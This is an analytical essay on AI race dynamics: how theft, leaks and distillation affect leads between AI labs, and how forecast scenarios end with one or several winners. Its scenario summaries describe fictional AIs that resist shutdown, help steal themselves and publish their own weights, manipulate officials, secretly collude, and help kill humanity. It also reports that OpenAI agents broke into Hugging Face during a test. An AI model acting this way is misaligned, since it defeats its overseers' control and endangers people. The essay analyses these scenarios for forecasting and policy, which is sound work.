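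Epoch AI's model does not include a race between companies. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about how companies compete, and left competition for later work. An optional setting makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to the rest of society, so the world invests less in AI. Similarly, real companies miss out on some of the benefits of their research when rivals can copy their discoveries. Easy copying could therefore slow the leader by making research less profitable, as well as help the follower catch up.

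The models compare as follows:

| Model | What it simulates | Whether knowledge spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | The world economy and its largest training run | Completely and at once, because the world shares one level of algorithms |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | One AI project | There is no rival for it to reach |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | AI improving its own algorithms without extra chips | There is no rival for it to reach |
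| *GATE* | The world economy under one planner | The world shares one level of algorithms, and an optional setting lowers investment because the benefits spread |

Davidson's growth rates probably overstate how fast a single company would progress, because his simulation counts research and chips from the whole world. It starts with 1.6 million people working on software research in 2022, which he says is 10 to 100 times too high for AI, though he found that this hardly affects the results. It also assumes that whoever runs the largest training run can use every discovery. A real company has only part of the world's researchers and chips, and its rivals keep secrets from it, so each month of its lead would probably give it a smaller capability gap than the worked example suggests.

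A growth curve doesn't show whether a follower would stay a fixed time behind the leader or progress at its own, slower rate. One person could therefore use the curve to predict several strong projects, while another could use it to predict a single winner.

### What Davidson concludes about leads

Davidson doesn't simulate rivals, but he argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* that a faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread around the world. Other things being equal, fewer projects would then matter, and one would be more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world completely.

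Davidson also explains how a small lead in time could become a large lead in ability. If algorithms can improve by many orders of magnitude without new chips, the first project to build human-level AI could make most of that progress within months. He doesn't say how many months of lead would be enough, and his model can't be used to calculate it.

In his later work, the answer depends on which part of AI development speeds up. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe a software explosion, one in which AI also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also expands chip production. They think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries.

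This expectation is reasonable because a company could run a software explosion inside data centres it already has. Expanding chip production would require factories, machines, materials and energy from many suppliers, who could demand a share of the benefits or sell to its rivals too. Factories also take time to build, so a lead of a few months would be less valuable, at least at first.

The two kinds of explosion could also follow one another. Davidson and colleagues think that even if a software explosion never happened or soon levelled off, the others could start gradually and later become very fast. A company that won the software stage might therefore still need other countries' factories for the next one. Its bargaining position would depend on how far ahead it was by then and whether its AI could help replace those suppliers. A country that already controlled most of the supply chain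 would have much less need to share.

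## What leaks from leader to follower

The compute-centric models either assume that every discovery spreads at once or include no one it could spread to. Real leakage falls between these extremes, and its effect depends on what the follower gets. A follower that steals a finished AI model can catch up to that model's level, while one that learns the leader's training methods can reuse them on its next model.

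| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still has to do | Time before it benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | One finished model | Get the model running well on its own chips | About a month in *AI 2027* |
| Stolen secrets | Part of the leader's research | Build the method into a model of its own | Weeks for a small change, months if it needs a large training run |
| Publication and open weights | Whatever a developer chooses to release | The same as for stolen weights or secrets | The same, plus the wait for the release |
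| Training on another model's outputs | Some of the skills of a model it can query | Collect answers and train on them | Under two months in one alleged case |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief can run stolen weights immediately, without doing more research. A stolen method can improve several generations of models, but only for someone with enough chips, data and engineers. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have gained no new model to use, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

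Stolen weights shorten a follower's lag once, while a steady supply of secrets keeps raising its speed for as long as the supply lasts. Publication brings all followers closer to the leader without giving any of them an advantage over the others.

### Leakage in *AI 2027*

In early 2026, an open-weight model matches Agent-0, which was OpenBrain's best public model a few months before. Anyone with enough chips can now run a model that good. OpenBrain keeps its research advantage because its researchers are already using Agent-1. It responds to the open-weight model by releasing Agent-1.

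China's intelligence agencies have been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets all along. In mid-2026 they plan to steal a model's weights as well, but they expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They could steal Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk losing the chance. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

Before the theft of Agent-2, DeepCent is about six months behind. According to the AI Futures Project, DeepCent then needs about a month to get its mixed collection of chips working almost as efficiently as the American ones, partly by using Agent-2 on the problem. Agent-2 is a month old by that point, so the theft cuts the lag from about six months to about one.

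By August the lag is two months, so DeepCent has made four months of OpenBrain's progress in the five months since March. The story doesn't separate the last spy's contribution from DeepCent's own research. If the chip shortage held DeepCent to half of OpenBrain's speed, the stolen secrets supplied about a month and a half of that progress. If DeepCent worked at 76% of OpenBrain's speed, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula gives, the secrets supplied very little of it.

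In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before American investigators catch the spy in August. These secrets could remain useful for some time. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 in about three weeks on a large part of its cluster, so DeepCent would need about six weeks with half the chips. This might explain why DeepCent is still only two months behind in October, after the leaks have stopped.

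In the story, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails. Its spies regularly obtain secrets from American companies, but Russia gets little use out of them because it has no major AI project. This agrees with the RAND analysis, in which the value of a stolen method depends on the thief's other resources.

### The security levels behind the story

The thefts in *AI 2027* are based on estimates in Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), which starts from RAND's five-level security scale. A company at level 2 can resist individual professional hackers, and one at level 3 can resist criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 protects against the ordinary operations of foreign intelligence agencies, and level 5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

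Dean rates weights and secrets separately. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping that kind of attacker from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of the ten most valuable kilobytes of text from the past month's research. A kilobyte is about one long paragraph. A frontier model's weights take up about two terabytes, or two billion times as much. (Dean puts the difference at about a million times, which doesn't match his own figures.)

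| Date | Security of OpenBrain's or real American companies' weights | Security of secrets | Employees with access to important secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Level 2, perhaps 3 at Google | Even a fairly amateur attempt might succeed | About 1,000 |
| 2026 | Level 3 | Below level 3 | About 2,000 |
| Mid-2027, after the theft | Level 4 | One spy still has access | About 200 |
| End of 2027 | Near level 5 | The spy is gone, but level 5 comes only in 2028 | About 100 |

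OpenBrain's security is at level 3 when China steals Agent-2, and level 3 by definition doesn't protect against a state. The theft therefore follows from assuming that security would improve no faster than this and that China would try.

The number of spies is a rougher guess. Dean assumes that 0.5% of the people with access are leaking secrets at first, based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. He expects the share to peak at 1% in 2026, or 20 of 2,000 people. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one spy would be 87%, so it is reasonable for the story to include one in mid-2027. But with 100 employees the chance would still be 63%, so for the leak to stop completely, OpenBrain's vetting has to be much better at removing spies than at removing everyone else.

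There is less evidence about real companies. Dean's ratings for December 2024 are an outsider's estimates, though he polled security professionals on some related questions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation into American AI security, reported severe vulnerabilities and warned that data centres depend on components made in China. It also said that several foreign powers had probably penetrated the leading companies.

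Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI and security and concluded that many leading developers might already have the basic protections for secrets that levels 1 and 2 require, and that an ordinary company could probably reach level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers work and limit their travel and communication, and might need government help. These judgments are about what each level would take, and don't establish which level any company has reached.

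### What Aschenbrenner thinks poor security costs

Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that stealing algorithmic secrets was the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He thought export controls made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies. He also estimated that algorithmic progress made computing about three times as productive each year (half an order of magnitude), so a leak of one year's progress would cancel out the controls.

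His rate has some support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, almost a threefold gain each year. But he also estimated that secrets are worth a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and the measured lag between American and Chinese models is too short for that to be true, unless leaks have kept the lag short.

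He separately argues that stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, because China would still have lacked the methods for building the next model. But if China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, he wrote, that model could find the methods itself, and "any lead the US had would vanish".

If China stole a US model and needed a month to get it running, the United States would still have a one-month lead, which it could extend if it had more chips. But if China had the larger computing clusters, as Aschenbrenner thought possible in Situational Awareness, a stolen automated researcher could put China ahead.

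Companies have resisted strict security partly because it slows their researchers down. Aschenbrenner considers a 10% slowdown, which would set a leader back about 1.2 months a year. A country would benefit overall if the measures prevented its rival from gaining more than that. But American competitors that skipped the measures could overtake a company that adopted them, so he thinks the government has to be involved.

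He also thinks secrets are easier to protect than they seem, because only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough. Some trading firms keep valuable methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. But those firms mostly have to worry about other firms, while an AI company would have to keep its secrets from the intelligence agencies of a major power.

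The US government has so far not responded as Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that American policy has instead moved toward commercial deals and looser export controls.

### How much copying from outputs helps

Training one model on another's answers is called *distillation*. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model against the competitor's rules.

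Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic said Moonshot alone had collected over 23 million between May and July. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its own, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If this is true, anyone who tested Moonshot's chatbot online might have been testing Claude. Evaluators who download a model's weights and run it themselves avoid this problem.

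OpenAI made its own accusation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). American government agencies have accused six Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry has rejected such accusations as having no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, and Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation.

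Even if every accusation is correct, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI industry relies on copying. The only estimate in months, from the Institute for Progress, is that copying closes about half of a 13-month gap.

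Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much a follower can copy from a leader's model. The Insider reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. The public got access to Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, so Moonshot would have had less than two months to collect the outputs, train on them and release the result. Yet Kimi K3 was more than four months behind the American frontier on the broader of two measures. If the accusation is true, Moonshot quickly copied some of a new model's skills but didn't come close to copying all of them.

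Anthropic's recent attempt to stop the practice could have provided better evidence. The company said its new safeguards had cut copiers' data collection by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models had then fallen further behind, that would have suggested copying mattered a great deal. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's newest model, whose defences were weaker. Nobody has published the records needed to confirm this. If it happened, one company's safeguards do little to protect the American lead unless its competitors adopt them too.

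It is also unclear how much protection a 90% cut gives. Such a cut would still have left Moonshot with 2.3 million of its 23 million exchanges, and a well-chosen tenth of the data might provide much more than a tenth of the benefit.

The effects of publication and staff movement are even harder to separate from a follower's own work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks in early 2025 while reporting that it used about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They credit this partly to better algorithms. However, the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, and analysts estimated that it had spent over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could learn from them. Dean assumes that Chinese companies are too far behind for their research to help the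 leaders, which may underestimate how much leaders learn from followers.

The experts RAND consulted considered leaks through people highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can give away an important idea in conversation without meaning to, and one who changes jobs takes years of knowledge along. No one has estimated how many months of a lead are lost this way. The leading American companies recruit from the same small group of researchers, so these leaks may help explain why they are only weeks apart. But the companies also have similar chips and could have made the same discoveries independently.

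### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic thinks a lot depends on leakage. Its May 2026 paper describes two possible versions of 2028 that differ mainly in whether China can still get American chips and the outputs of American models.

In one version, the US government has stopped most chip smuggling, kept Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When American companies make a major advance in 2028, China doesn't have anything similar until 2029 or 2030.

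In the other version, the government has left these routes open or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies train on American models' outputs and use the models as research assistants. Using them for research could matter more during a takeoff, because it would give a Chinese company nearly the same progress multiplier as an American company using the same public model. Anthropic adds that China could get more military and economic benefit from a slightly weaker model if it adopted the model faster.

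Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument beyond holding back competitors, because it sells Claude, one of the models it accuses them of copying. China's commerce ministry disputes the accusations but has an obvious interest of its own. Fortune (2026) questioned where standard industry practice begins, a doubt that doesn't depend on either side's interests. If companies in other industries may learn from a rival's product, it isn't obvious which uses of a model's answers should count as theft.

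The two versions also change several things, so we can't tell from them how much of the lead would come from stopping distillation and how much from restricting chips. The Institute for Progress estimate suggests that ending all copying would leave a lead of about 13 months, which is at the bottom of Anthropic's range. A lead of 24 months would probably require the hardware gap to grow as well. The paper cites a study in which tighter controls give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China. 80,000 Hours estimates that the ratio is already 16, so the two figures must measure different things.

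A company needs chips to train on the answers it has collected, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to make distillation less effective. It also considers the objection that a chip shortage will push Chinese companies to invent better algorithms. It answers that these companies have not made up for the shortage so far, and that finding better algorithms also takes chips. This is reasonable, but the short measured lag suggests that Chinese companies have made up for a good part of the shortage, through copying, their own research or both.

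### When a stolen model is already out of date

A takeoff makes each month of the leader's research more valuable. If the computing power needed for a given result normally halves every eight months, a month of the leader's secrets makes algorithms about 9% more efficient. The same month would make them 2.4 times as efficient if AI sped up research tenfold.

But whatever a follower steals also goes out of date sooner. Suppose the leader has a method that a rival would need a year of human-only research to discover. Without AI speeding up its research, the rival saves a year by stealing it. Once the rival's own AI makes its research 10 times faster, it could find the method in about five weeks, so stealing it saves only that much time.

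For weights, the effect on the lag is simple, provided the follower would otherwise have stayed the same time behind:

new lag = the old lag or the age of the stolen model when the follower can use it, whichever is shorter

The table applies this to the dates and multipliers in *AI 2027*. Only the theft of Agent-2 happens in the story. The last column shows how much research the follower skips, measured by the time human researchers alone would need to do it.

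| Theft | Old lag | Age of the model when usable | New lag | Research skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, February 2027 | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | About 10 months |
| A quick theft, usable in August 2027 | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | About 13 months |
| A slow theft, usable in August 2027 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| The same slow theft by a project further behind | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | About 8 months |

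A quick theft in August shortens DeepCent's lag by only one month, compared with five for the theft of Agent-2, but it lets DeepCent skip slightly more research. A slow theft doesn't help DeepCent, because by the time it can use the stolen model, it has built something just as good.

After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain restricts the data connections out of its data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that a similar theft would then take more than three months. DeepCent would need another month to get the model running, so the model would be at least four months old by then. Theft would still be possible, but the restriction only has to make it slower than DeepCent's own progress. This depends on the model being large, about ten terabytes in the story, so the restriction would give less protection if equally capable models became much smaller.

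Copying from outputs becomes less useful in the same way, because a follower can only query models that the leader has made available. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview fifteen weeks before the public got a similar model. If a follower then needs up to two months to copy what it can, the skills it gains are around five months old. Such skills are useful to a company six months behind, but they would not have helped DeepCent in August 2027.

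Improving security could take longer than a fast takeoff. Dean expects that raising the protection of weights from level 3 to level 5 would take about twelve months, even if the government made it a top priority. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence. A company that started this work only when takeoff began would therefore have to rely on slowing thieves down. If a model took four months to steal and set up, that delay could work against a rival two months behind, but a rival six months behind would still gain from the theft.

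## Which scenarios end with one winner and which with several

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent in October 2027, when a committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has one ending in which the committee votes 6–4 in favor and another in which it votes 6–4 against, so two people changing their votes would change the ending.

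An outcome is *unipolar* if one project or state ends with overwhelming power, and *multipolar* if several keep enough power to constrain one another. In both endings, the United States and China sign a treaty even though one side is well ahead, so a large capability gap may not lead straight to a unipolar outcome.

### Keeping the lead

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and OpenBrain's lead grows from two months to three by November. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's managers argue to the president that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

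Agent-4 has meanwhile built Agent-5, a superintelligent AI researcher that secretly works to protect Agent-4. Both are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. During 2028, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. DeepCent's AI, also misaligned, makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries build robot factories and arm themselves.

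In 2029, the two governments agree to stop the arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. But the AIs design it to serve their own interests, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone. The United States keeps its lead throughout but loses as completely as China does. The lead even helps Agent-5, because fear of losing it is one of the main reasons officials keep giving Agent-5 more power.

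### Spending the lead

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in dozens of outside safety researchers. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. OpenBrain then spends October training Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 in September, and DeepCent catches up by December.

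To make up for the lost time, the president gets OpenBrain more chips. In November, he uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The competitors' chief executives cooperate in return for a place in the combined project's leadership. OpenBrain then has five times as many chips as DeepCent.

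OpenBrain gets back to Agent-4's October level in January 2028 and builds a superintelligence in April, about four months later than in the race ending. In February, its research multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. If OpenBrain's multiplier grows at a constant percentage rate from 70 in January to 200 in February, DeepCent is about eight days behind. At these multipliers, eight days of research equals about four years of human-only research.

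The extra chips matter more than those eight days. Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula puts DeepCent at 53% of OpenBrain's speed. At that rate, if the two were level in December, DeepCent would be about three and a half months behind in April. If DeepCent still had half as many chips as OpenBrain, as it did before the president acted, it would be only about five weeks behind. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by 25% in December and by 40% in February, though Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain too.

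In the story, DeepCent has an AI that is superhuman at everything by June, only two months after OpenBrain does. China may therefore do better than the authors' own formula implies, unless that AI is much weaker than OpenBrain's.

A government can recover from a slowdown by moving trailing companies' chips to the leader, but this works only once, and only if those companies own a lot of chips that can be moved quickly. The AI Futures Project stresses that the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. In that ending, OpenBrain's researchers solve the safety problem within about three months, and nobody knows whether real researchers could.

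### What DeepCent still has to bargain with

The AI Futures Project expects an international race to superintelligence to end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The leader would eventually gain a decisive military advantage, so its rivals would have a reason to negotiate or fight before then.

In the slowdown ending, China can still do a lot of damage in the meantime. It has nuclear weapons and hints that it might use them. It has been preparing to invade Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. By mid-2028 it also has factories full of robots.

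A research lead is hard to turn into a military victory partly because industrial production takes time to grow. The AI Futures Project estimates that an economy of robots building more robots would double about once a year if it couldn't trade with the ordinary economy. At that rate, a three-month lead would give a country only 19% more robots than its rival. Trade would speed up growth, but even if the robot economy doubled every six months, the same lead would give the country only 41% more robots. Better weapon designs would add to the advantage, but an attack on a nuclear power would still have to work almost perfectly.

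Even a much weaker country can expect something from a deal. Suppose the leader would win a war nine times out of ten, but the war would destroy a fifth of everything the two sides want. By fighting, the leader can expect 72% of the original total (90% of the remaining 80%), and the follower 8%. Any deal that gives the follower between 8% and 28% is better for both than fighting.

Such a deal only works if each side believes the other will keep it. In *AI 2027*, the two countries' AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Each country replaces its old chips at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. Once most chips are running Consensus-1, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to overcome the AI running on its own chips.

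In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, DeepCent's AI is misaligned and doesn't care about the Chinese government, so it secretly negotiates with OpenBrain's AI, Safer-4. Under their deal, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent's AI gets the rest, including a few percent more for helping to overthrow the Chinese government. The coup takes place in 2030, and countries then join a world government under American control.

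In this scenario, the capability gap produces one winning state, but about two years after superintelligence arrives, and the Americans have to make concessions to get it. The result also depends on China's AI being disloyal. If it had been loyal to Beijing, the same treaty could have left two powers in place, even with the same lead and chips.

### When the follower has time to overtake

In Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), the same starting point leads to different winners depending on the speed of takeoff. China moves ahead of the United States in one branch, which never happens in *AI 2027*. Dean wrote the story on three Sundays and warned that it was not very well researched and that its endings were weak, so its exact numbers deserve little weight, but its reasoning is more useful.

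American companies fully automate coding by January 2033. In the fast branch, the leading company's AI already chooses experiments about as well as the company's median researcher. The company owns the equivalent of 400 million Nvidia H100 chips and uses 100 million of them for research, up from 20 million. A month later, the AI matches the best human researchers. It then helps invent algorithms that learn from a thousandth as much data, and by the end of the summer the company has a superintelligence.

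China's spies can pass on the leading company's exact algorithms and code, but this doesn't help China much because the company trained its coding AI for more than six months on data from its users, which China can't quickly reproduce. The company also guards the weights well until release. Its nearest competitors are two American companies that automate coding two months after it does.

The leader spends about two months working out how to make its next AI love people. It starts training when it fears that competitors have found or stolen the same algorithms. The United States wins the race but then loses control of the AI, which is fond of humanity for a while until its goals drift and it eventually destroys the Earth.

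In the slow branch, companies discover how to make AIs learn continually from the work they do. Progress then depends on how many AIs are in use and how much experience they collect. Chinese spies report the discovery, and within a few months several Chinese and American companies have independently made the same one. Dean puts superintelligence about 18 months after the superhuman coder by default, but in the story it takes about 29 months, partly because China and the United States sabotage each other.

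This gives China time to use its industry. In early 2032 it has 200 million robots, while the United States has 40 million that cost five times as much each. Robots help build China's chip factories, and by early 2034 a Chinese company pays $500 for computing power that costs an American company $2,500. American companies spend two to three times as much in total, but at those prices China gets 1.7 to 2.5 times as many chips. It also has five times as many AI researchers, or twice as many after adjusting for quality.

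Dean's chip production figures give a less clear result. China makes half as much computing power as the West in early 2031, and its production then grows eightfold by 2034 while Western production grows fourfold. This brings China only level with the West, which matters because chip production helps decide the winner in this scenario.

In one scenario, China fully automates AI research in late 2034 and has a superintelligence by June 2035, with the United States four months behind. The lead is decisive because the superintelligence runs an economy of a billion robots that doubles every month, so it grows 16-fold in four months. If the economy doubled yearly, as in *AI 2027*, it would grow by only 26% in that time. China uses its industry to build air defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

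Dean explains in a footnote that he links the speed of takeoff to the winner because the United States starts with more chips. A fast takeoff is over before China can catch up, while a slow one gives China time to build chips and robots and put them to use. A fast takeoff also gives people less time to learn how to control their AI. Dean doesn't think China is more likely than the United States to keep control of its AI. China does so in his story because it wins the slow takeoff.

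The link between takeoff speed and who wins depends on the forecast for Chinese industry. After writing his story, Dean became less confident that China would build its own advanced chipmaking machines as early as the story describes. He had treated those dates as his median forecast but now gives them about a 30% chance. If China took longer, a slow takeoff might just prolong the American lead. Anthropic's two 2028 scenarios also depend on chips, but in them American policy largely determines how many China gets.

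It is safer to treat the speed of takeoff and the number of leading projects as separate questions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* does this by combining fast or gradual progress with centralised or decentralised development. It has five main scenarios with two endings each, so speed alone doesn't determine who wins.

### Three American companies and a stolen AI

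Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors. At the start of 2027, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are one month behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. Veld also changes Agent-4's behaviour because he thinks an AI that capable would resist being shut down.

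By August, OpenBrain's two American competitors are doing research more slowly and falling further behind. Elaris has an advantage in computing power, but for months it keeps its AI reasoning in readable text, which is safer but less efficient. Theft, mergers and government orders later change the ranking.

China steals Agent-2 early in the year and Agent-4 in October. Agent-4 secretly helps with its own theft in order to gain chips and an ally outside OpenBrain. Also in October, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. China is now ahead, so the president sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and the United States narrowly regains the lead in December.

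Meanwhile, Agent-4 has published its own weights and offered its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it because they fear an American superintelligence more than they distrust Agent-4. An Iranian drone swarm then hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI progress continues.

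The AIs negotiate a settlement that secretly divides the resources in space. Deep-2, the Chinese AI, gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3, the Elaris model, holds the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Governments sign a public treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI chips for the first few months. Later, Consensus-1 enforces both the division of space and a speed limit on AI development. On Earth, a world government led by the United States eventually replaces China's government.

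The stronger side gets a surprisingly small share. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over by force, yet they get 75% of space. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and would rather accept a small share than risk everything, while the other two are willing to gamble. This could explain why Agent-4 and Deep-2 get more than 10%, but it is harder to see why the United States gives up so much when its lead is growing, unless it cares far more about Earth than about space.

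Kokotajlo commented that the upheaval and the treaty felt a bit too fast and optimistic, although similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. Veld chose the version in which the treaty holds partly because it was easier to work out.

Veld was surprised that his ending was so similar to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He first tried two others, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something about the world or just a lack of imagination. He took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and worked closely with its authors, so the two endings shouldn't count as independent evidence that such races end in a deal.

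### Agreeing on a slower pace

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China reach an agreement before an intelligence explosion. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries ban runaway self-improvement and spend about a decade on safety, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing the same interview with Kokotajlo, stress that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction.

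The plan assumes that the two countries don't trust each other and would otherwise race. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that a deal has to remove each country's fear that the other is secretly speeding up. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If progress is steady, a two-month lead covers a sixth of a one-year takeoff but only a sixtieth of a ten-year one. In the slower takeoff, several companies in several countries could keep developing AI without any getting far ahead.

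In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the countries would check on each other by moving almost all their chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could inspect the other's equipment and its use. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips also went to these data centres. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. The United States could then be confident that it knew about at least 98.5% of China's chips.

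Whether this is enough depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula gives a secret project with the other 1.5% of China's chips about 19% of the speed it would have with all of them, though this stretches the formula far beyond the cases they made it for. At that speed, the secret project could overtake legal projects if the treaty held them to a tenth of their natural speed. But if research speed fell in proportion to the number of chips, the secret project would run at 1.5% of full speed and pose little danger. The true figure is probably well below 19%, because AIs doing research need chips to think as well as to run experiments.

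Some readers would prefer a complete ban on developing superintelligence. The main argument against this, which hardlyworking1 gives in *Executive summary*, is that treaties don't last forever. If a ban collapsed after 30 years, the race would start again, perhaps in worse conditions. The same reviewer wished the plan had more on what happens if AI improves more slowly than its authors expect.

A consultant to the project published a longer critique when the plan came out. The project had paid for the criticism and asked for it in writing, but did not review it before publication. The consultant objects to the plan's form, which falls somewhere between a forecast and a recommendation. Readers can't tell whether the plan has people hand control to AIs in 2040 because the authors want this or because they think nothing slower is possible.

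The consultant also doubts that a race with China should be the starting assumption. Well before superintelligence, AI could upset the balance of power inside each country. Republicans and Democrats might each fear that the other side would use it against them, and China's leaders might fear losing control of the population. Both governments could then become cautious for domestic reasons, whereas treating a race as inevitable could help cause one. If this is right, an agreement needs less elaborate inspection and more support from domestic laws. This is a plausible account of what politicians worry about today, but it doesn't show what they would do if they believed a rival was months from a decisive weapon.

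The last objection is that the plan assumes a sharp takeoff too readily. AI systems have improved enormously on tests but have changed the world much less than people would have expected from those scores. Kokotajlo rejected this criticism, pointing out that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argued that speeding up AI research inside those companies is a real-world effect, probably the most important one.

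### Would a leader really slow down?

The safer endings require the leader to give up lead time. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead long enough to allow a six-month pause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses up its whole two-month lead, and only after a leak to the press causes a public outcry. The company in Dean's fast branch waits about as long as its lead over its American competitors, then goes ahead because it fears them.

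OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

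Companies in a close race have been willing to lose at least a few weeks, but they acted after their systems had already caused trouble. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee has to decide whether to pause on suggestive evidence alone. A pause would also set a company back further during a takeoff, when two weeks could equal almost a year of human-only research.

The labs seem less willing to slow down for long by themselves. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on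 its own only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that.

A company that is weeks ahead can pause briefly and stay ahead, but it has little reason to give up months unless its competitors slow down too. This pattern fits *AI 2040* better than the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

### The scenarios compared

In the table, takeoff starts with the superhuman coder and ends with superintelligence, except where a treaty interrupts it.

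| Scenario | Lag at the start of takeoff | Length of takeoff | Follower's resources | Leakage | Ending |
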